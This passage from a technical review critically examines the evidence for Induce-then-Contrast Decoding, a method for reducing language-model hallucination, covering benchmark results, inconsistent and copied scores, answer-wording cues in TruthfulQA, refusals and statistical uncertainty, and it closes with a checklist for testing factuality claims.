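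Sheng and colleagues report exact match and F1, which here gives partial credit for shared words. An exact match earns full marks on both, so F1 should never be the lower score. On Natural Questions, however, it is lower for every method they list, and ICD has an F1 of 24.38 and an exact match of 26.23. They may have counted any response that contains the reference answer as an exact match, in which case the surrounding words would lower F1. The comparison between methods can still be fair, but the "exact match" label is probably wrong.

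### Text the model writes

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama2-7B-Chat for biographies of 500 people. ICD raised FActScore from 63.8 to 66.3 while barely changing how often the model answered or how much it wrote. The average biography had roughly 15.7 unsupported statements out of 46.6 with ICD, compared with 16.5 out of 45.7 without it. The improvement may be real, but a reader would hardly notice it.

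The paper also notes that the 7B model with ICD scores higher than the 70B chat model, which scored 64.4. But the 7B model was already within 0.6 points of the 70B model without ICD, and the 70B model wrote about roughly half of the people on the list, compared with around 36% for the 7B model with ICD. If the additional people were more obscure, the larger model had the harder task.

ITI and DoLa lowered FActScore, to 62.4 and 61.3. Subtracting the 7B chat model from the 70B one lowered the larger model's score from 64.4 to 60.3, but subtracting the 7B model from the 13B one raised the larger model's score slightly, from 52.5 to 53.5. Zhang and colleagues overlook this gain when they write that none of the rival methods improved FActScore.

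As a second check, GPT-4 compared biographies of 80 people written with ICD and with greedy decoding. It preferred ICD's version for factual accuracy 32 times and the greedy version 17 times, and called the other 31 a tie. If the two methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. GPT-4 rated fluency and relevance nearly even, with 16 or 17 wins for ICD and 14 or 15 for greedy decoding, which supports the claim that the subtraction doesn't make the writing worse.

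Sheng and colleagues found that RCD beat ICD on written TruthfulQA answers. They give no result for greedy decoding, so their test doesn't show whether ICD's answers are more truthful than the original model's, or whether the large multiple-choice gains carry over to free text. ICD was less evasive than ordinary contrastive decoding. It declined 23.5% of the questions and gave informative answers 77.65% of the time, compared with 30% and 42.25% for ordinary contrastive decoding.

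Yang and colleagues also tested ICD on longer replies in conversations that draw on stored facts and on longer answers to general requests. They scored both with FactKB, a classifier trained to judge factual consistency. ICD raised the score from 70.54 to 75.32 on the conversations and from 76.43 to 83.52 on the general requests. These gains are larger than the one on biographies, but FactKB judges each response as a whole instead of checking each statement.

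Yang and colleagues also give an example in which ICD fails. When asked how long diamonds last, Llama2-7B-Chat answered that graphite decomposes after 10 to 15 million years. With ICD, its answer was about diamonds, but it wrongly described them as fossilised tree sap, which is amber, and gave their lifespan as 5 to 8 billion years.

### Summaries and spotting errors

Yang and colleagues tested news summarization on 1,000 articles from XSum, a collection of BBC stories with one-sentence summaries. ICD raised the FactKB score from 38.79 to 70.26. Ordinary contrastive decoding reached 67.30 (91% of ICD's gain) and DoLa reached 65.13 (84%), both without a model trained to hallucinate. SH2, which doesn't use one either, scored 71.22, slightly more than ICD.

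The low starting score may be part of the explanation. When Jiang and colleagues tested DoLa on XSum, FactKB went from 46.53 to 47.68 on Llama3-8B-Instruct and from 47.21 to 47.15 on LLaMA-7B. Yang and colleagues found that the same method gained 26 points on Llama2-7B-Chat. The models differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but the discrepancy is large. Llama2-7B-Chat tends to add conversational phrases such as "Of course!", which may lower its FactKB score. If so, any contrastive method that made the summaries plainer would raise the score. ICD's summaries did move closer in wording to the reference summaries, and ROUGE-L, which measures this overlap, rose from 13.29 to 16.85.

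Yang and colleagues also asked the model to judge whether a reply in a conversation contained a hallucination. ICD raised F1 from 51.58 to 63.93, mostly by increasing recall, the share of target cases the model identified, from 62.5% to 90.3%. The model was putting far more replies into the target category, rightly or wrongly, and accuracy rose only from 45.13% to 47.24%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. With about equal numbers of true and false replies, putting every reply into the target category would give an F1 of about 67, higher than ICD's.

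### Reasoning and general ability

ICD could also weaken a model's other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested for this with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

ICD raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on GSM8K by 1.57 points and lowered its score on StrategyQA by 0.22, or about five of the 2,288 questions. On Mistral v0.2, GSM8K fell from 43.09 to 42.07 and StrategyQA rose from 67.87 to 68.17. Llama2-7B-Chat gained 0.08 on GSM8K and 0.80 on StrategyQA. The six changes amount to an average gain of about a quarter of a point, so ICD seems to have little effect on this kind of reasoning. Ordinary contrastive decoding did much worse on Llama 2, scoring 15.04 on GSM8K and 58.42 on StrategyQA, compared with 21.64 and 63.67 for greedy decoding.

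Zhang and colleagues claim that ICD preserves the original model's abilities, and suggest that users can therefore trust it. With ICD, Llama2-7B-Chat's score went from 46.35 to 46.02 on MMLU, an exam covering academic and professional subjects, and from 66.41 to 67.29 on ARC, a set of school science questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, the share of the model's responses that GPT-4 Turbo preferred rose from 4.91% to 5.17%, or about two of the test's 805 prompts.

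Sheng and colleagues got a similar result on MMLU, where accuracy slipped from 0.472 to 0.467. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, accuracy fell much more, from 0.548 to 0.498. That is about 59 more wrong answers on the standard test set of 1,172 questions, too many to dismiss as noise.

The two ARC results probably come from different tests. Zhang and colleagues label theirs only "ARC", and their greedy score is 11.6 points higher than Sheng and colleagues' for the same model, so they may have included the easier questions. The hallucinating models may also differ, since Sheng and colleagues trained theirs on several sets of false data. Their RCD scored 0.550 on ARC-Challenge, so subtracting a model trained on falsehoods doesn't always cause this damage. Still, anyone adopting ICD should test the finished system on ordinary tasks instead of relying on the claim that it does no harm.

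### Repeated tests and copied scores

Three teams report different MC1 scores for what should be nearly the same experiment, subtracting a fine-tuned Llama2-7B-Base from Llama2-7B-Chat. Zhang and colleagues got 46.32, a gain of 8.7 points over greedy decoding. Chen and colleagues got 45.09, a gain of 8.1 points. Guo and colleagues got 40.5, a gain of 2.9 points, which is a third of the gain Zhang and colleagues originally reported.

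The other two scores hardly differ. MC2 was 69.08, 69.10 and 69.7, and MC3 was 41.25, 41.59 and 41.3. The low MC1 is therefore hard to explain, because a weaker hallucinating model would normally lower all three scores, and MC3, like MC1, depends on true answers scoring higher than every false one. Guo and colleagues may have calculated MC1 differently, or their hallucinating model may have ranked the single best answers differently from the other true ones. Either way, the gains on MC2 and MC3 have better support than the gain on MC1.

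Other papers report the original result, but probably without rerunning the experiment. Yang and colleagues, Sheng and colleagues and *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucination with Faithful Finetuning* all give 46.32, 69.08 and 41.25, which match the original scores to the second decimal. Sheng and colleagues also give the same scores as Zhang and colleagues for the 13B and 70B models. Chen and colleagues' ICD scores for Llama2-13B-Chat, Baichuan2 and the earlier Mistral match the original ones too. The gains of 13 points on Llama2-70B-Chat and 19 on Mistral therefore probably each come from a single experiment.

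The biography result has no clear replication either. Guo and colleagues list a FActScore of 66.3 for ICD, with 36.1% of prompts answered and 46.6 statements per answer. All three figures match the original paper's, as do those for every other method the two papers share, so they may not come from a new run.

Reusing published scores is normal, but it can pair a score with the wrong baseline. Jiang and colleagues report an MC1 of 28.15 for ordinary contrastive decoding, which they mark as taken from earlier research. Zhang and colleagues had obtained that score by subtracting the 7B chat model from the 13B chat model, which scores 37.75 by itself. Jiang and colleagues compare it with the 7B base model, which scores 28.51 in their tests. Contrastive decoding therefore appears to make almost no difference, although it lowered the 13B chat model's score by almost ten points.

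SH2's results seem to contain the opposite mistake. *Faithful Finetuning* reports that SH2 raises Llama2-7B's MC1 from 24.60 to 33.90, a gain of about nine points. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues list the same 33.90 under Llama2-7B-Chat, where it looks like a loss of three or four points. Part of ICD's lead over SH2 on Llama 2 therefore comes from comparing a chat model with a base model. ITI's FACTOR scores have a similar problem. *Faithful Finetuning* lists two of them, 53.28 and 43.82, under the first-generation LLaMA-7B, but Chen and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues list them under Llama2-7B-Chat, so at least one of those labels must be wrong.

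These errors mostly affect the rival methods' scores. They make ICD's lead over some rivals less certain, but not its gain over greedy decoding.

### The age of the models

The newest model in these tests is Llama3-8B-Instruct, from April 2024, and the largest is Llama2-70B-Chat, from 2023. All the others have between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues published their comparison in January 2026 but used Llama 2. Nobody seems to have published a test of ICD on a model released in 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works on current models.

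*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested 15 related methods, but not ICD, on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, other language models judged 59% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers both truthful and informative when it used greedy decoding, compared with 58% for the best version of DoLa, 57% for ordinary contrastive decoding and 56% for ITI.

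With only 100 questions, differences of one to three points mean little, and the test could easily have missed a modest gain. Sun calculates that even a test using all 817 questions can't reliably detect an effect smaller than about 4.8 points. But ICD raised the same model's multiple-choice score by 18.6 points, and a gain that large in written answers should be visible even in a small sample.

Strengthening the contrast made the model more cautious. As Sun increased the weight on the subtracted model from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of truthful answers rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. The share that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. The 66% at a weight of 0.1 is higher than the 59% for greedy decoding, which seems to conflict with Sun's conclusion that no such method beat a simple change of temperature. Sun's main comparison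 uses a weight of 0.5, and a lower weight might have done better.

Asking the model to reason step by step before answering helped more. On 200 TruthfulQA questions, it raised the share of truthful and informative answers from 61% to 73%, and on TriviaQA it raised the score from 75.6 to 81.2. It doesn't require false data or a second model, though the model may have to write more. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, step-by-step reasoning raised the TriviaQA score by 16 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score from 76.1% to 75.5%. Nobody has compared it with ICD on the same model.

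## Checking whether a gain means fewer false statements

ICD raised Llama2-7B-Chat's MC1 score on TruthfulQA by 8.7 points but its FActScore by only 2.5. A score can rise because the model makes fewer false statements, but it can also rise because the model declines to answer more often, or because of the benchmark's scoring method or the wording of its reference answers. The tests below help distinguish these causes, and most need no new training.

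### What a fixed-answer score measures

On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 and switch off the plausibility constraint. Adding up the token scores over a whole answer then gives

log P(answer) − log P′(answer)

where P is the original model's probability for the whole answer and P′ is the hallucinating model's. Only the ratio of the two counts. An answer that the original model would almost never write can rank first, as long as the hallucinating model gives it very little probability too.

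| Answer | Original model | Hallucinating model | Ratio (β = 1) | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| False | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

The last column squares the original model's probability before dividing, as β = 2 requires. The original model is 40 times as likely to write this false answer as the true one. At β = 1, ICD ranks the true answer first, so MC1 counts the question as correct. At β = 2, the setting for biographies, the false answer scores 8 times as high as the true one.

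Anyone who plans to generate text should therefore repeat the multiple-choice test at the β they will use. Zhang and colleagues give no TruthfulQA scores at β = 2, so it is unclear how much of the 8.7-point gain would remain.

A further problem with MC2 is that the contrast slightly changes what it measures. In the example, the original model's MC2 is 0.0001 ÷ 0.0041, or 0.02, which is a share of probability. After the contrast it is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83, which is a share of ratios. Subtracting a model from itself would give every answer a score of zero, and MC2 would then be the proportion of reference answers that are true, for example 43% if a question has three true answers and four false ones. A contrast that only evens out the answers' scores will move MC2 towards this proportion, so it is worth reporting for the whole benchmark beside the greedy score.

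All this assumes that the code adds up the contrasted scores as they are. It might instead apply softmax at every token first, as Zhang and colleagues' printed formula does when choosing the next word. At β = 1 with no constraint, if the two models agreed exactly, all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would score zero, and softmax would give each a probability of 1/32,000. An answer two tokens longer than its rival would then be about a billion times less probable. Real models don't agree exactly, but softmax would still heavily penalize long answers.

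The README for Zhang and colleagues' code names truthfulqa.sh as the script that runs this test, so a reader can start there to find out whether the code renormalises the scores. A quick check is to raise e to the power of each token's score at one position and add up the results. A total of 1 means it does, and a total in the thousands means it doesn't.

### Cues in TruthfulQA's answers

A program can pick many of TruthfulQA's true answers without knowing any facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions. One of its rules is to choose the odd one out, because the false options often paraphrase one another. TruthfulQA's creators responded with the two-option version in January 2025. They found that models scored about the same on both versions, and concluded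 in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that past results are probably valid.

Choosing the odd one out doesn't work when a program scores each answer separately, as in the ICD experiments. Cues within a single answer could still matter, and Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found such cues even in the revised version. They trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of negations mattered most, and accuracy dropped to 62.5% without it. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

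Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since TruthfulQA's questions are about misconceptions and "No" is often the right reply. But it lets ICD score higher without getting any facts right. The answers to HaluEval's questions are mostly names, places or dates, so few of its false answers are likely to open with "No", and a copy trained on those false answers may rarely start that way. If the original model gives "No" a probability of 0.20 and the copy gives it 0.02, the subtraction adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the score of every answer that opens with "No", true or false. True answers open with a negation four times as often as false ones, so the benchmark score would go up.

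Length probably has the opposite effect. HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, so ICD may favour short answers. That would tend to lower its TruthfulQA score, because TruthfulQA's true answers are slightly longer than its false ones.

Nobody has measured either effect in ICD, but the existing models are enough to do it. One test uses only the false answers. If the subtraction raises the scores of false answers that open with a negation more than those of other false answers, it is rewarding the wording, because none of these answers is true. Another test leaves out the hallucinating model and adds a fixed bonus to the original model's score for every answer that opens with a negation. Someone could choose the size of the bonus using half of the questions and test it on the rest. If it reproduced most of ICD's gain, then favoring answers that open with a negation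 would be enough to get most of the gain without the hallucinating model.

Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned version of the data, removing the question pairs that most reinforced the six cues. This left 476 of 790 pairs and cut their classifier's accuracy to 52.2%. They also released 131 new questions on similar misconceptions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers contain hedges and open with negations while the true ones are plain statements. The classifier gets every one of these wrong. If ICD's gain mostly disappears on the 476 pairs and becomes a loss on the reversed questions, the cues probably explain much of the gain. A score on 131 questions has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about four points, so small changes on that set could easily be due to chance.

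Even the revised TruthfulQA may contain other cues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose between its answers without seeing the question, and the model was right 83% of the time. Their classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a version of the HellaSwag benchmark that other researchers had cleaned to remove such shortcuts, compared with 87% on the original HellaSwag.

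Chandak and colleagues recommend leaving out the answer options. The model answers in its own words, and a second model judges whether the answer matches a reference. On difficult maths problems, this method's agreement with an exact checker was 0.97, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when the second model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because the model got credit for questions it couldn't answer without the options.

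Answer matching works best when a question has one specific answer. Misconception questions can have many true answers, so anyone using it on TruthfulQA should give the second model the full lists of true and false reference answers.

### Subtracting a model trained on true answers

About half of ICD's MC1 gain comes from subtracting the base model, without any fine-tuning on false data. The other half could come from the falsehoods in the training set or from its style. The most direct way to find out is to train another copy on true answers to the same questions and subtract that instead.

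The true and false answers should match in everything except truth. HaluEval's correct answers are only a fifth as long as its false ones, so someone would have to expand an answer like "U.S. Highway 60" into a sentence about as long as its false counterpart, much as Guo and colleagues expanded short answers for DHI. Both copies should start from the base model and receive the same number of updates. Each also needs its own β, tuned on questions outside the test.

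Zhang and colleagues report MC1 gains of 4.2 for the untouched base model and 8.7 for the copy trained on false answers.

| Gain from the copy trained on true answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| About 8.7 | The falsehoods add nothing, and format or further training explains the gain |
| About 4.2 | The falsehoods explain all of the gain beyond the base model's |
| Well below 4.2 | The format hurts, and the falsehoods more than make up for it |

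At β = 1 the comparison is especially simple because the original model cancels out. For any answer, the ICD score with the false-trained copy minus the score with the true-trained copy is

log P(true-trained copy) − log P(false-trained copy)

If this difference tends to be larger for true answers than for false ones on unfamiliar questions, the copy has learned something general about falsehood from the false data. If not, it has learned little from that data that would help ICD on those questions.

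A variant is to train a copy of the model on the true answers after shuffling them between questions. This keeps the answers the same but makes almost every pairing wrong. The errors would be less plausible than HaluEval's, so a poor result would be weak evidence, but a good result would be hard to attribute to style.

The nearest published control is the version of DHI without its altered loss, but it settles little because its training data is uncertain.

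For biographies, the result would be harder to interpret. Llama 2 often made up facts after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on true biographies. Subtracting that model might help for the reason behind ICD, because its predictions are often false even though its training data was true. A gain would then show that ICD doesn't need false training data, but not that hallucination is irrelevant. Measuring how often each copy gets facts wrong would distinguish between these two possibilities.

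### Refusals

A model can avoid false statements by declining to answer. TruthfulQA's written-answer test counts "I have no comment" as true, so a model that always gave this reply would score 100% for truthfulness without answering any questions. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that refusals inflate the truth scores in their version of the test. The last column below excludes refusals, assuming that the scoring model marked all of them as true.

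| Method | Declined | Marked true | True among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive decoding | 29.98% | 70.21% | 57.5% |
| ICD | 23.50% | 62.85% | 51.4% |
| RCD | 23.13% | 68.05% | 58.4% |

By this estimate, nearly half of the answers ICD gave were false. Ordinary contrastive decoding does better on the same estimate, but only 19.23% of its responses were both true and informative, compared with 41.16% for ICD. Many of the contrastive decoding answers rated true were probably too vague to be wrong.

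Sheng and colleagues didn't test greedy decoding. A fair test would include it, with the same prompt, and separately count answers that are true and informative, false, or evasive. The share of false answers matters most here, and a single truth score doesn't show whether a change in the score came from better answers or more evasive ones.

The scoring model also makes mistakes. Lin and colleagues found that the judge they built from GPT-3 agreed with human ratings 90–96% of the time on models it hadn't seen. If its errors fall equally on true and false answers, 90% accuracy would shrink a real difference of 10 points to 8. The judge could also create a difference that isn't there if it tends to misjudge answers written in one method's style, so someone should check a sample of each method's answers by hand.

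FActScore leaves out refusals, and ICD wrote about seven fewer biographies than the original model, for 36.1% of the 500 prompts compared with 37.5%. (Neither percentage is possible with exactly 500 prompts, which would give multiples of 0.2, so the real total may have been slightly different.) Seven people sounds negligible, but suppose ICD had declined seven people whose biographies were entirely false and left all the others unchanged. The score would become

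63.8 × 37.5 ÷ 36.1 = 66.3

Zhang and colleagues report exactly this score for ICD. If the seven biographies had been 16% accurate, as ChatGPT's biographies of the least known people were, refusals would still explain 1.9 of the 2.5 points. There is no evidence that the seven were that inaccurate, and if their accuracy was typical, dropping them would not have changed the score. Comparing the methods only on people whom both wrote about would show how much of the gain came from refusals.

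It is also useful to count statements over all the prompts, because this credits a model for withholding a false biography and still shows how much it withheld. Multiplying the published averages gives roughly 3,100 unsupported statements for the original model and 2,830 for ICD, a fall of 9%. Supported statements rise from about 5,470 to 5,580, so ICD didn't achieve its gain by writing much less. But seven entirely false biographies would contain about 320 statements, so refusals could still account for the whole fall.

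### How certain is a gain of 2.5 points?

Only about 180 biographies contribute to each FActScore, and their individual scores are unpublished. Even if we assume those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the uncertainty in the gain still depends on how similar the two methods' biographies of the same person are.

| Correlation between the two scores | Standard error of the gain | 95% range for the gain |
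|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | −1.6 to 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.4 to 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 to 4.3 |

The correlation may well be high. In the Chuikov example, ICD changed only one digit of the opening sentence. If it is high, the gain is probably real, though it could be less than a point. These ranges account only for the choice of people, not for errors by ChatGPT, which checked the statements, or for differences between training runs. Training three hallucinating models with different random seeds would show how much the score varies.

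The comparison in which GPT-4 preferred ICD's biographies by 32 to 17 also has problems. The printed prompt told GPT-4 to choose one of the two biographies and didn't allow ties, yet 31 of the 80 comparisons were ties. Zhang and colleagues may have asked twice with the order reversed and recorded a tie when the verdicts differed. If so, the order alone changed GPT-4's verdict on factual accuracy for 39% of the people. The prompt also gave GPT-4 no reference text for checking the biographies. Adding each person's Wikipedia article would make the test much more informative.

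### Does the subtraction lower false tokens?

Even a real improvement on generated text doesn't show that ICD works the way its name suggests. Two studies of models that describe images examined how contrastive decoding affects individual tokens, and both found reasons for caution.

In July 2026, Bendre and colleagues had three models caption photographs using three contrastive methods. For each object word, they recorded whether the contrast raised or lowered its logit and whether the object was in the picture. In all nine combinations, the contrast raised the logits of invented objects more often than it lowered them. With Visual Contrastive Decoding on LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, it raised the logits of 66.5% of invented objects and 61.1% of real ones.

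Raising every logit by the same amount does not change the token probabilities, so the shift for invented objects matters only relative to the shift for real ones. By the average shift, the contrast favoured real objects in only four of the nine combinations, which is a poor record for methods meant to suppress invented ones. Those four include all three combinations with Self-Introspective Decoding, which hides the most informative parts of the image from the second run.

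They then replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average size and spread and kept the plausibility constraint. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Decoding method | Captions with an invented object |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | 57.2% |
| Noise matched to it | 51.4% |
| Self-Introspective Decoding | 51.8% |
| Noise matched to it | 51.5% |
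| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

Noise did at least as well as either method, and greedy decoding did best. Bendre and colleagues conclude that the apparent benefit came from the constraint, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding by removing unlikely tokens. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, adding the same constant to every "Yes" score gave 86.86% accuracy, better than greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods. The fixed bonus for "No" suggested above for TruthfulQA would test ICD in the same way.

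The CONCOR benchmark, which Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, gives a more mixed picture. For each of 2,000 photographs, it compares real objects with absent ones by measuring

(log p − log p′ for the real object) − (log p − log p′ for the absent one)

before the constraint removes anything. A positive result means the contrast favours the real object. The contrast did so for most questions with Instruction Contrastive Decoding, but for fewer than half with Visual Contrastive Decoding.

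The two studies partly disagree about Instruction Contrastive Decoding. Bendre and colleagues found that on LLaVA-1.5-7B it raised the scores of invented objects slightly more than those of real ones. The disagreement may come from the tasks, since CONCOR fixes the candidates and the preceding text, whereas in a caption the earlier words affect the later ones. Chen and colleagues showed that a more descriptive opening, with no extra objects, raised the share of continuations with an invented object from 20.0% to 31.7%. A token's score can therefore shift in the right direction while the finished caption gets worse.

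### Why the image studies are only indirect evidence

The methods in these studies run one model twice, so correct information present in both runs largely cancels. ICD's second model has different weights and was trained on falsehoods, which could make it assign more probability to wrong answers than to correct ones. Describing an object that isn't in a picture is also a different error from giving the wrong birth year.

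Bendre and colleagues' main explanation, that the constraint makes sampling more like greedy decoding, can't account for ICD's published gains either. Zhang and colleagues compare ICD with greedy decoding, so this effect wouldn't produce a gain over their baseline. They also don't use the constraint on TruthfulQA.

The noise control is still worth copying. At each step, a program can shuffle the hallucinating model's log-probabilities among the tokens that pass the constraint before subtracting them. This keeps the sizes of the penalties but removes any connection between a token's penalty and falsehood. The shuffle has to be different at each step, and several runs are necessary because a single run could improve factuality by chance. If the shuffled version improves factuality as much as ICD does, the gain doesn't come from the hallucinating model's information about likely falsehoods.

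CONCOR's measure is also easy to adapt. The same calculation, applied at the first token where a true answer and a false one differ, shows whether ICD shifts the scores towards the true answer. The false answers should include the original model's own mistakes, since suppressing errors that model would never make doesn't help.

### The best reply: short answers

The strongest evidence for ICD comes from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The model writes its own answers on these benchmarks, so it can't benefit from cues in a list of options, and it gets no credit for refusing. Sheng and colleagues found that ICD beat greedy decoding by 4.4 points on TriviaQA and 2.7 on Natural Questions with the best set of false training data, and by at least 2.1 points with every set they tried.

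ICD's gain of 2.7 percentage points on Natural Questions is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are consistent with the usual test set of 3,610 questions, on which ICD would have answered about 99 more correctly, and the standard error of that difference is about one percentage point or less. Longer answers don't explain the gain either, because extra words would lower F1, which also rose, from 21.45 to 24.38.

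These results are good evidence that the complete system answers more questions correctly, but weaker evidence that training on falsehoods is the reason. When Sheng and colleagues subtracted the copy they had trained with random noise, MC1 barely improved and accuracy on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR fell from 56.96 to 38.92. Yet the same system scored 50.88 on TriviaQA and 26.26 on Natural Questions, almost the same as ordinary ICD, so what the copy had learned seems to have made little difference on these two tests. All the copies started from Llama2-7B-Base, so the contrast between Meta's chat and base versions may account for most of the gain there. Subtracting the untouched base model on the same questions would be an easy way to test this.

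A model can also give more correct answers without giving fewer false ones, if it declines fewer questions. Suppose the original model gets 235 of 1,000 questions right and 565 wrong, and declines 200. If ICD gets 262 right and 638 wrong, and declines 100, its accuracy rises by 2.7 points, but it makes 73 more false statements. ICD declined slightly more often than the original model on biographies, so it may not have declined less often on these two tests, but Sheng and colleagues don't report refusals for either.

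### A short checklist

For a claimed improvement in factuality, these checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Find out how the code calculates multiple-choice scores, and repeat the test with the β used for generation.
2. Compare with greedy decoding from the same original model, using the same prompt and judge.
3. Count correct, false and declined answers separately, over all the prompts.
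4. Compare the methods on the prompts that both answered, and give a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Repeat TruthfulQA on the 476 cleaned pairs and the reversed questions, and check whether answers that open with "No" gain regardless of truth.
6. Subtract the untouched base model, then shuffled penalties, and see how much of the gain remains.
7. Have the system write answers to factual questions outside TruthfulQA, and check them against references.
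8. Train a matching copy on true answers and subtract it, ideally with several random seeds for both copies.
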